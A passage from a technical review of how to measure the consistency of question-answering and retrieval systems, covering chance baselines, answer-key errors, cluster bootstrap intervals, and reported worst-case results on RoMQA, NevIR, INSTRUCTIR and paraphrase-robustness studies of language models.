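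The two effects can cancel out, so a system with large gaps in its knowledge and a habit of ignoring "not" could score at the baseline. To separate them, the tester can also match questions on topic difficulty, judged by other systems' scores or by simple questions about the individual facts. Using the tested system's own scores for this would be circular, because the matching would remove the pattern under study.

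The choice of which features to match also affects how much of the drop counts as inconsistency. If testers don't match on negation, a system's general weakness on negated questions can show up as inconsistency. Matching on negation includes that weakness in the baseline, so only the rest of the drop counts. The difference between the two results suggests how much of the drop is due to negation. Very fine matching leaves too few questions to shuffle, so a tester with a small dataset may have to match only on the number of correct answers and one other feature.

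A similar control helps when a new method appears to improve consistency. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) asks each question in two languages and checks whether the answers agree. A perfectly accurate model's answers would always agree, so a gain in accuracy is enough to raise agreement. The paper therefore compares methods separately for pairs with two, one or no correct answers. Two correct answers nearly always agree, and a correct answer rarely agrees with a wrong one, so most of the information comes from pairs where both answers are wrong. A tester who measures agreement should report the number of such pairs.

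### What bad labels cost

Chance baselines compare a system with its own average, but they do not detect errors in the answer key. Even a system that makes no mistakes will lose marks where the key is wrong. If 5% of questions have a wrong label and the bad labels fall independently, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of five-question clusters will have no bad label, and the perfect system will lose the other 23%.

| Wrong labels | Lost with 3 questions | Lost with 5 questions | Lost with 10 questions |
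|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |

Bad labels cause a smaller loss when they fall in the same clusters, as happens when one missing birthplace makes several answer keys wrong. If the 5% of labels that are bad filled whole clusters, only 5% of clusters would be lost.

With F1, a flawed key takes away only part of the score, but it takes away more when the answer set is short. If the key omits one of ten correct names, a perfect system scores 0.95. If it omits one of two, the system scores 0.67. The narrowest question in a cluster has the fewest answers and often sets the minimum, so bad labels lower F1 most on the questions that often determine the worst-case score.

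#### False errors in RoMQA

Chen and colleagues manually checked 100 RoMQA answers marked as false and found that 48 were not truly false. Of these, 22 differed from a listed answer only in name or level of detail: 6 were other names for it, 7 were vaguer and 9 were more specific. The 16 vaguer or more specific answers are debatable, since "electronics" is true but unhelpful when someone asks what Apple makes and the listed answer is "iPhone". Excluding them lowers the count from 48 to 32. In the same check on QAMPARI, 62 of 100 answers were not truly false, including 32 that were more specific than a listed answer.

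Such errors can greatly change a system's measured precision. The system that Chen and colleagues audited had an average precision of only 15% on RoMQA. Counting 32% of its supposedly false answers as correct would raise that to roughly 42%, and counting 48% as correct would raise it to roughly 56%. These figures are approximate because the published precision is an average over questions, while the sample is of individual answers, and because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points.

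The audit's 48% figure covers only answers already marked as false, where mistakes in the key are bound to concentrate, so it is not the share of bad labels in RoMQA as a whole. The figure also comes from the open setting. In the closed setting, aliases cause no trouble, but the key may still omit a correct candidate.

#### Regrading physics benchmarks

The better a system is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from faults in the test or its grading. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck six physics benchmarks. The physicists sorted cases into flaws in the question or its reference answer, mistakes by the automatic grader, and genuine errors by the model, GPT-5.6-Sol. In one case, the grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer gave the same quantity as (√6/18)*P*.

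| Benchmark | Flawed question or key | Grader mistake | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of the 308 cases. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, though, the reviewers checked every question in their sample, including some the model may have passed. For the other four benchmarks, they checked only questions the model had failed, and it was at fault in 12 of 250.

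Two people reviewed 196 of these 250 questions and gave different labels to 56 of them. A third review settled those disagreements, most of which were over whether the question or the grader was at fault. For 22 of the 196 questions (11%), the reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault. They also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them.

The corrected scores are much higher, but some deserve less weight than others. On HLE-Physics, the model's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in an earlier run. If the model had scored zero on those 86 and nothing else had changed, removing them would have raised its score to 82%, so the exclusions alone could explain the increase. Removing flawed questions is right, but nobody checked for flaws in the questions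 the model had passed. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores come from different sets of questions, but they point out that the model often solved a removed question correctly and only the answer key was wrong.

CMT-Benchmark offers a cleaner comparison. Physicists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29, removed one and used the same grader before and after. The score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Because 30 of the original 50 questions had a flaw, only about 6% of randomly drawn clusters of three would contain no flawed questions. We could learn very little about any model from a low worst-case score on such clusters.

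#### Checking the labels in a cluster test

None of the physics benchmarks scores clusters, but their lesson about audits also applies to benchmarks that do. Checking only the clusters that a system fails can only raise its score, and it favors whichever system the tester chose to audit. It is better to draw whole clusters at random, whether passed or failed, and have experts check every question in them without knowing how any system answered. The tester can then estimate the label error rate and rescore all systems on the corrected clusters.

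If correcting all the labels is too expensive, the estimated rate of bad labels can still be used for a rough adjustment. Suppose experts find no bad labels in 77% of clusters of five, and a system's all-correct rate is 60%. If the system's errors are unrelated to the bad labels, its true rate is about 60/77, or 78%. That assumption is doubtful for obscure topics, which are hard both for systems and for the people who write the answer keys, so the adjusted figure should be reported alongside the original.

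### Error bars

A bootstrap gives error bars for all these scores. The tester draws clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, so some clusters appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recalculates the per-question score, the worst-case score, the drop and the share kept, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each score gives its interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software with a function that resamples whole clusters this way. To compare two systems, the tester should use the same drawn clusters for both and calculate the interval for the difference.

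Drawing single questions instead would break up the clusters and usually make the interval for the per-question score too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the two approaches on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, the standard error was 1.34 points when the calculation allowed for clusters and 0.44 when it did not. Allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which asks each math question in several languages, and 1.1 times as large on the reading test RACE-H.

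The design effect explains these differences. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, gives it as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where ρ is the correlation within a cluster and *n* is the average number of questions per cluster. With four questions per cluster and a correlation of one third, the design effect is 2, so 400 questions in 100 clusters give as precise an estimate as 200 independent questions. The worst-case score doesn't need this correction, because it has one value per cluster.

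The bootstrap is less reliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for both accuracy and F1 were too narrow on small tests. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian method built on the beta-binomial model was reliable at every sample size they tried, but it estimates average accuracy, not the minimum. For an all-correct rate, each cluster either passes or fails, so the tester can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples. If a system passes all 20 clusters in a test, the bootstrap gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

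Intervals of this kind don't account for bad labels. Adding more clusters makes them narrower, but if the answer key is wrong for 5% of questions, the score will converge to the wrong value.

### What to report

- The number of clusters, and how many have each number of questions.
- The per-question score, the worst-case score, the drop and the share kept.
- The chance baseline, with the features used to match questions.
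- The worst-case score of a trivial system on the same clusters.
- The estimated rate of bad labels, how the tester chose the clusters to check, and the scores after correction.
- Intervals based on whole clusters, including one for the difference between the worst-case score and the chance baseline.
- The score for every question, with its cluster and type, so that others can repeat the calculations.

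## How far retrieval-based systems fall

Zhong and colleagues introduced RoMQA in 2022 and published per-question and worst-case scores for a range of systems. The models are long out of date, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but they still show how much retrieval helped and what it left unsolved.

### The systems in the RoMQA tests

Three of the systems, Tk-Instruct (3 billion parameters), OPT (175 billion) and GPT-3, were large language models that answered from memory. The researchers did not train these models on RoMQA, but gave them either a question alone or a question preceded by four or eight worked examples. They trained the other systems, which were versions of the much smaller language model BART-large, on RoMQA's 11,000 training questions. One version answered from memory and another read retrieved text.

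In the closed setting, BART evaluated one candidate at a time, using sentences found by the two-step search described earlier for Gilbert Amy. The first step searched for the candidate's name with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. This keyword search came first because search by meaning tends to miss rare, specific names. The second step used DPR (dense passage retrieval) to search by meaning, keeping sentences whose similarity to the question was above 0.65, a cutoff the researchers tuned on the training questions.

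The open setting has no candidate names to look up, so DPR searched with the question itself and BART wrote out the whole list of answers. Judging all 2.9 million entities individually would have taken one graphics card about 33 years, since it needed ten hours to judge 100 candidates for each test question.

### RoMQA test scores

Each BART score is an average over five training runs.

| Setting and measure | System | Per-question | Worst-case | Drop | Share kept |
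|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, F1 | Select every candidate | 33.5 | 12.8 | 20.7 | 38% |
| Closed, F1 | Tk-Instruct, no examples | 34.0 | 12.8 | 21.2 | 38% |
| Closed, F1 | Tk-Instruct, 4 examples | 33.1 | 12.5 | 20.6 | 38% |
| Closed, F1 | OPT, no examples | 36.0 | 14.0 | 22.0 | 39% |
| Closed, F1 | OPT, 8 examples | 38.5 | 15.5 | 23.0 | 40% |
| Closed, F1 | BART | 35.5 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 29% |
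| Closed, F1 | BART with retrieval | 63.8 | 37.9 | 25.9 | 59% |
| Closed, F1 | BART with gold evidence | 95.0 | 83.4 | 11.6 | 88% |
| Open, F1 | GPT-3, 8 examples | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 9% |
| Open, F1 | BART | 32.6 | 11.5 | 21.1 | 35% |
| Open, F1 | BART with retrieval | 41.0 | 18.4 | 22.6 | 45% |
| Open, precision at 10 | OPT, 8 examples | 5.6 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 2% |
| Open, precision at 10 | GPT-3, 8 examples | 12.6 | 1.0 | 11.6 | 8% |
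| Open, precision at 10 | BART | 45.7 | 19.7 | 26.0 | 43% |
| Open, precision at 10 | BART with retrieval | 56.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 | 63% |

The table omits the weakest open-setting results, which were at most 2.2 for F1 and 5.1 for precision at 10, with worst-case scores of 0.2 or less. The best precision at 10 quoted in the paper's introduction, 58.6, comes from the development set.

In the closed setting, the large language models did little better than selecting every candidate. Retrieval raised BART's per-question F1 by 28 points and its worst-case F1 by almost as much. Without retrieval, BART scored slightly higher than the select-everything baseline on average but lower in the worst case. The difference in averages is about one standard deviation across training runs and could be noise, while the worst-case difference is about two.

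In the closed setting, BART with retrieval returned exactly the right list for only 7.0% of questions, and it did so for every question in only 0.7% of clusters. If errors were independent, the cluster figure would be about 0.03% with three questions per cluster (0.07³), roughly a twentieth of the observed rate. BART's perfect lists were therefore concentrated in a few easy clusters.

### Why the drop and the share kept disagree

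BART with retrieval has the largest drop of the eight closed-setting systems, which makes it the least robust by that measure, but it keeps the second-largest share of its score, behind only the version with gold evidence. It also has by far the highest worst-case score of the closed-setting systems that don't use gold evidence.

The drop in points is misleading here because a system with a low initial score has few points to lose. GPT-3's precision at 10 in the open setting and the F1 of BART with gold evidence in the closed setting both fell by 11.6 points, but GPT-3 kept 8% of its score and BART kept 88%. With retrieval, BART's F1 drop in the open setting grew from 21.1 to 22.6 points, but the share of its F1 that it kept rose from 35% to 45%.

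The share kept has the opposite weakness, because it tends to rise with accuracy even when errors are independent. Neither statistic can replace the worst-case score, which is what matters to someone who needs every answer in the cluster to be correct.

### What gold evidence says about retrieval

BART's worst-case F1 rose from 37.9 to 83.4 when it received gold evidence instead of retrieved sentences. Search errors explain only part of this 45.5-point difference, because gold evidence also leaves BART with less to work out.

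Gold evidence contains only sentences that support one of the question's constraints. For "Who was a pianist born in Paris?", the evidence on David Fray includes the sentence that describes him as a French classical pianist but not the one about his birth in Tarbes. BART can therefore exclude Fray because no sentence covers his birthplace, without having to infer that someone born in Tarbes was not born in Paris. A real search could easily return the Tarbes sentence, or one about a concert in Paris, and the model would have to interpret it.

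Zhong and colleagues therefore call the gold-evidence score overly optimistic. The 45.5-point drop reflects both missing sentences and the difficulty of interpreting irrelevant or conflicting ones. To separate the two, a tester could give the reader every available sentence about each candidate, including those that count against it. Any remaining errors would then come from reading rather than retrieval.

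Even with ideal evidence, BART's worst-case F1 was 11.6 points below its per-question F1, so a better search could not have closed that gap.

### Which questions in a cluster fail

Models tend to do worst on the questions in a RoMQA cluster that have more constraints or fewer correct answers. In the pianist cluster, the hardest question is probably the one about classical pianists born in Paris, which has all three constraints and the shortest answer list. The question about Paris-born pianists of any kind should be easier.

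Zhong and colleagues also found that, across the whole test, questions were easier if they used relations that apply to many entities. Their analysis doesn't separate negated questions from the rest, so it can't show whether "not" causes more failures than any other added constraint.

### Questions that differ by a word or two

In the closed setting, the RoMQA system could start its search from a candidate's name. Most systems have only the question to search with, and two questions with different answers can have almost the same wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested systems on such pairs in *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*. One pair asks where the *Titanic* made its maiden voyage from (Southampton) and where it made its maiden voyage to (New York).

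They started from training questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, because systems do well on questions they have trained on. An early GPT-3 model called InstructGPT proposed ten variants of each. The researchers kept a variant only if it met these conditions:

- It differed from the original by at most three words.
- Its numerical representation had a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original's.
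- A separate model did not classify it as a paraphrase.
- It had a different answer.

Two people had to agree on each answer unless InstructGPT's answer matched a Google answer box or the first annotator's answer. This produced 2,293 edited questions. Another 1,050 came from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had rewritten ambiguous questions to make them specific.

DPR struggles with such pairs because its training never compares one question with another. It only moves a question's vector closer to that of a passage that answers it and away from those of other passages. A one-word edit therefore barely changes the vector, and so about 70% of the passages DPR retrieved for an edited question were the same ones it retrieved for the original.

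The table compares results on the edited questions with results on ordinary test questions. In each case, a separate model read the top five passages and answered. The last two rows show results after an extra form of training, described below.

| | Ordinary test questions | Edited, AmbigQA | Edited, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five passages contain the answer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 57.3% |
| System answers correctly | 43.2% | 19.7% | 25.8% |
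| Top five contain the answer, after extra training | 70.8% | 52.3% | 58.7% |
| System answers correctly, after extra training | 44.7% | 21.8% | 26.7% |

Accuracy was about 63% on the original questions, but this comparison is generous because the system had been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues don't report the all-correct rate, which is how often the system answered both questions in a pair correctly. This rate can't be higher than the accuracy on the edited questions, so it was at most 20% for AmbigQA and 26% for InstructGPT.

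The paper describes retrieval as the bottleneck, but its figures suggest that worse retrieval caused only about half of the fall in accuracy. On ordinary questions, there were 62% as many correct answers as successful searches (43.2/70.0). If that ratio had held for the two sets of edited questions, accuracy would have been 31% and 35%, but it was 20% and 26%. With BM25, search success on the InstructGPT questions fell by less than 3 points, but answer accuracy fell by 8.

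Some of the remaining loss may come from grading. The answer key lists an average of 1.8 acceptable answers for an ordinary test question but only 1.2 for an edited question from InstructGPT, so a reasonable answer to an edited question is more likely to be marked wrong.

#### What the extra training changed

Zhang and colleagues then added the missing comparison between questions. They gathered 33,000 minimally edited questions from a machine-written collection and trained DPR to keep each original away from its edited version. If *s* is the similarity between the numbers for two questions, the simplest version of the method minimizes

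$$L = L_{\text{passages}} + \lambda\, s(q, q^-)$$

where *L*<sub>passages</sub> is DPR's usual training loss, *q* is the original question, *q*⁻ is the edited one, and λ sets how much the new term counts. Other versions also used paraphrases, which DPR learned to keep close to the original.

The training reduced the overlap between the retrieved passages but increased correct answers by only 1 to 2 points. Ordinary questions improved by about as much, so the gap between them and the edited questions hardly changed. Compared with a DPR model trained on an equal number of random extra questions, which is a fairer baseline, the gap was about 3 points smaller for AmbigQA and 1 point smaller for InstructGPT. The version with the least overlap was not the best at retrieval, so fetching different passages was not enough by itself.

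### Newer systems on RoMQA

Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed newer results on RoMQA, using a system called RI2VER. It retrieves 1,000 passages per question, and a language model reads the top 200 one at a time, listing every possible answer. The system then splits the question into simple checks, such as whether a person taught at a particular school, and searches for one more passage for each factual check. It keeps only the answers that pass every check.

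For a negative constraint, the system checks the positive version and rejects any name for which the answer is yes. If the search found nothing about a pianist's birthplace, the pianist would stay on the list of people not born in Paris. The system therefore treats missing information as false, the same assumption that can put wrong names in RoMQA's answer keys.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
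|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 22.3 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no retrieval | 18.2 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 200 passages together | 21.3 | 15.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 200 passages one at a time | 12.9 | 40.2 | 14.4 |
| RI2VER with Llama 3.1 8B | 15.4 | 32.1 | 15.8 |
| RI2VER with Llama 3.1 70B | 19.6 | 31.5 | 19.2 |

The system found far more correct names when it read passages one at a time. The checks then removed many wrong names, but also some correct ones. Chen and colleagues inspected 100 of the correct names that were removed and found that 73 lacked enough evidence in the retrieved passages, while the checking model had misjudged 26.

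The best F1 of 19.2 isn't comparable to BART's 41.0 in 2022. BART had trained on thousands of RoMQA questions, so it could learn what kinds of names the answer key contains, and it reached 32.6 even without retrieval. The Llama models and GPT-4o had no such training. The newer figures also come from the development set, with a different search method and a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o is more comparable to GPT-3, which also answered from memory without training on RoMQA and scored 4.4. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

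Chen and colleagues don't report a worst-case score, so we can't tell from their results whether consistency has improved since 2022. But they ran the system on all 7,000 development questions, which are grouped into clusters, so anyone with their saved answers could calculate the score without running a model again.

Retrieval has improved. BM25 beat meaning-based search on RoMQA in 2022, but Chen and colleagues found that NV-Embed-v2, a modern meaning-based system, beat BM25 by a wide margin.

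### Pairs of queries that differ by a negation

A retrieval system that performs better on average may still ignore negation. The NevIR test isolates this problem, and *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reran it with newer models. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, one matching each document. For example, one document might state that a box is locked and the other that it is unlocked. A system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so the score is an all-correct rate for clusters of two. Random ranking would score 25%.

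| Method | Model | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| Matches words | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Represents query and document separately | DPR | 6.5% |
| Represents query and document separately | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Represents query and document separately | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Reads query and document together | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
| Language model orders the documents | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
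| Language model orders the documents | o3-mini | 77.3% |

The older methods score far below chance because they tend to put the same document first for both queries, which makes one ranking right and the other wrong. If DPR ranks about half of the individual queries correctly, its score of 6.5% implies a correlation of about −0.74 between its results on the two queries in a pair. Scattered errors could not explain this pattern, so it is clear evidence of inconsistency.

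Methods that process the query and the document together do much better, but they are too slow to run on a whole collection. In practice, they reorder the results of a faster search and can't recover a document that search missed.

Training on NevIR helped every type of model tested. One model that represents queries and documents separately reached a score of about 50%, but it became much worse at ordinary search, and the improvement did not carry over to ExcluIR, a test with queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Only a model that reads the query and document together improved on both tests. The type of negation in the training data may matter too. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) generated data with a balanced mix of negation types and found that models trained on it learned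 NevIR faster.

A question-answering system can still answer correctly when its retriever fails on NevIR. If it retrieves ten passages, it may pass both documents to the reader, which can then identify the one that applies. The order matters most when the wrong documents fill all ten places. This could easily happen with a query for classical pianists not born in Paris if the retriever favors pages that mention Paris.

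### The lowest ranking score across instructions

RoMQA's worst-case score has also spread to tests of search alone. *INSTRUCTIR* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites it as an inspiration for a test that keeps the query the same but changes the description of the user. For example, someone writing about climate change for children needs a different article than a scientist does. The test has 1,267 queries, with an average of 7.8 user descriptions each.

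The test uses nDCG@10, which gives more credit the higher a relevant document appears in the top ten. If only one document is relevant and it appears at rank *r*, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

The score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth and zero for anything lower. Oh and colleagues take the lowest score for each query and average those minimums.

Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, ran the test on 33 search methods, including the six below.

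| Method | Average nDCG@10 | Worst-case nDCG@10 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM | 0.951 | 0.753 | 79% |
| LLM2Vec | 0.916 | 0.639 | 70% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.873 | 0.498 | 57% |
| BM25 | 0.766 | 0.277 | 36% |
| coCondenser | 0.744 | 0.367 | 49% |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.686 | 0.142 | 21% |

BM25 beats coCondenser on average but loses to it in the worst case, so the choice of score can decide which method a developer picks. With about eight descriptions per query, chance alone could produce a large drop from the average to the worst-case score. If each ranking scored either 1 or 0 and errors were independent, GritLM's average would imply a worst-case score of about 0.68 and BM25's about 0.12. Both scored higher, but partial credit would raise the minimum even if errors were independent, so a tester would need a permutation baseline to tell how much of the drop is due to chance.

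The answer key is another possible cause. In a test by Oh and colleagues, people choosing the best passage for a query and description picked the intended one only 76.5% of the time, so some descriptions may have more than one reasonable match.

Results for the same method can also vary greatly between papers. INSTRUCTOR-large scored 0.488 on average and 0.221 in the worst case in the original tests, but 0.887 and 0.562 in Velev's. The cause is unclear, but Velev found that methods that take a written prompt can be extremely sensitive to its wording.

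#### Reversed instructions

*Beyond Content Relevance* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a related test that adds negation. It attaches instructions about features such as a document's language, length or intended audience to 600 queries, then reverses each instruction. GPT-4o, which reordered the results of another search method, did best. Its nDCG@10 averaged 74.2 out of 100 with both the normal and the reversed instructions, but its worst-case scores were 53.0 and 58.0 respectively. GritLM averaged about 66 with both, and its worst-case scores were 44.2 and 48.3. These drops from average to worst case are smaller than many in the previous table, partly because each query has fewer than three instructions of each kind.

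Zhou and colleagues object that a single odd result can determine the minimum. This is a fair objection if the result comes from a faulty label, but the minimum is meant to capture real failures. Their stricter alternative counts a success only if the target document rises in the ranking when it matches the instruction and falls when the instruction excludes it. GPT-4o succeeded in 32.1% of cases and GritLM in 6.9%. Both figures are probably too low as measures of understanding, because a document that already ranks first can't rise, so it always counts as a failure.

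### Rewordings that change the search

Rewording a question can change which passages a system finds, even when the meaning stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) measures how often the needed passages appear in the top five. On HotpotQA, a search model called BGE scored 71.8% with the original questions and 69.3% with more formal versions, but only 47.8% with the heaviest level of typing errors. Adding unnecessary words hurt BM25 much more than BGE. BM25's score on HotpotQA fell from 60.8% to 44.7%, because it doesn't distinguish padding from the words that matter, while BGE's fell only to 66.9%.

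A model can give the same answer even when the search results differ. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates retrieval from answer generation for Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the model received the five passages retrieved for each paraphrase of a question, and in the other, it received the passages retrieved for the original question with every paraphrase. Another language model judged whether the answers gave the same information.

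| Dataset | Overlap between retrieved passages | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| ELI5 | 27.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% |

The overlap is the number of passages two paraphrases share, divided by the number of distinct passages they retrieve in total. An overlap of 32.5% means they share about two and a half of the five passages each retrieves. Holding the passages fixed removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The rest came from the language model, which gave different answers to different wordings of a question even with identical evidence. Random sampling was turned off, so run-to-run variation is an unlikely explanation.

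TriviaQA has one of the lowest overlaps but the highest agreement, perhaps because many different passages contain the same well-known facts. Measuring overlap is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the answers agree.

Some newer systems also decide whether to search, so a question's wording can affect the result in another way. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's decisions on original questions with its decisions on two human rewrites of each. On the worst dataset, at least one rewrite changed the decision for 55% of questions.

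Accuracy fell as well. One system that plans its own searches answered 63.4% of the original 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, but 50.6% when they contained spelling errors. Many people would struggle to read some of the misspelled questions, such as "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri". But rewrites by people lowered accuracy at least as much when the same system used a different search method. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.8% with spelling errors and to 43.4% with the rewrites, although people rewrote only 100 questions per dataset. Jang and colleagues score each kind of rewording separately and don't give an all-correct rate. If a cluster contained the original question and its misspelled version, the system with the first search method could answer both correctly at most 50.6% of the time.

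## How far language models fall

Without a search tool, a language model has to answer from memory or from premises in its prompt. When Zhong and colleagues tested such models on RoMQA in 2022, GPT-3's worst-case precision at 10 was 8% of its per-question score, and OPT's was 2%. Later researchers have used other kinds of clusters, and few have calculated a worst-case score. Some check whether answers stay the same when the wording changes, and others check whether the answers can all be true together.

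None of the studies cited here tests Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026. Scores for older models don't measure how consistent these three are.

### Stable but wrong answers

The newest study, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, October 2026), measures stability under rewording. It tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 finance questions from each of four sources. Three sources are sets of multiple-choice exam questions, and the fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables.

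The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each kind of change. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the model's answers to the original and the variants agreed, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
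| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong about six times as often as consistent ones, so inconsistency is a useful warning. But because 90% of the answers were consistent, they still contained 60% of the errors. Accepting only consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

In 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The true share may be higher, because about 96% of them have an agreement score of 1, which the paper defines as identical answers throughout.

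Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly every time will be marked consistently wrong. This is most likely on FinQA, because its answers are free-form numbers and a difference in rounding or units could also count as an error. On FinQA, 83% of the errors were consistent, compared with 48% on the easiest exam. Ansari and colleagues regraded physics benchmarks and showed how large this effect can be.

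The two models also shared 159 consistent errors, compared with 45 expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking a second model would not catch these errors. However, the figure of 45 assumes that all questions are equally difficult. Hard questions and faulty answer keys would both make the models fail together.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. All 23,170 observations come from 800 questions, so a repeated error on one question can count many times. Also, one of the ten changes reverses the question's meaning, so a model that repeats its first answer there does not account for the change.

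### Correct under every wording

Rewordings of a question can also form a cluster in which every answer must be correct. Faghih and colleagues' strict score is the all-correct rate for such clusters. They tested 13 models with random sampling turned off. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts.

| | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
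|---|---|---|
| Original wording correct | 76.3% | 38.3% |
| Average over all wordings | 73.7% | 37.4% |
| Every wording correct | 58.5% | 25.0% |
| At least one wording correct | 85.7% | 49.2% |

Rewording the questions barely changed average accuracy, but GPT-4.1 answered 27% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly with some wordings and incorrectly with others. A user who happened to choose a bad wording would get a wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly.

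GPT-4.1's strict score is 15 points below its average score on TruthfulQA and 12 points below on SimpleQA. Independent errors would cause larger drops. With only two wordings per question, they would give a strict score of 54% on TruthfulQA (0.737²) and 14% on SimpleQA, and more wordings would lower these figures further. GPT-4.1's errors are therefore concentrated in particular questions, as we'd expect if it has learned some facts well and others hardly at all.

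The strict scores for mathematics are less reliable. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, one table in the paper gives 70.0% and another gives 87.2%, although both define the score as the share correct across all paraphrases. The average over wordings is 89.7%, so the drop from the average to the strict score could be 19.7 points or 2.5 points.

### Judging candidates and listing them

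*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen et al., August 2026) compares two ways of asking for the same set of answers. It measures correctness in each, but does not require every answer in a cluster to be right.

The simplest test uses 240 lists of 15 English words. Each list comes with a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". In the judging version, the model sees one word at a time and decides whether that word satisfies the rule. In the listing version, it sees all 15 words and writes out the ones that satisfy the rule. Since the prompt contains both the rule and the candidates, a failure can't be due to a missing fact.

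| Model | Judging F1 | Listing F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.932 | 0.673 | 0.259 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's gap is too small to distinguish from zero, probably because the model can judge the words one by one before it writes the list. The reasoning results come from 120 lists instead of 240.

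The ranking of the two newer models depends on the task. On lists of numbers with rules such as "is prime", GPT-5.1 had a smaller gap than Claude Opus 4.8 (0.04 compared with 0.14) when both models answered without reasoning.

Part of the problem is the mechanics of writing a list. Words that were not among the 15 made up 42% of Qwen2.5-3B's output, but the 14-billion-parameter version almost never wrote such words. When the larger model had to mark every word as in or out, and so no longer had to decide when to stop, its F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below the 0.76 it reached by judging one word at a time. The same model scored 0.999 when asked to write the rule as a short computer program, so it could clearly represent the rule.

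Reasoning helped less reliably when no simple rule defined the set. Chen and colleagues also asked models to write tests that accept correct programs and reject faulty ones. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 on this task from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

The task closest to an open question about pianists was listing synonyms from memory. Qwen2.5-72B found 58% of the synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, for the meanings it was given. The researchers didn't test the effect of reasoning on this task, so the good results on word lists may not carry over to questions that require recall.

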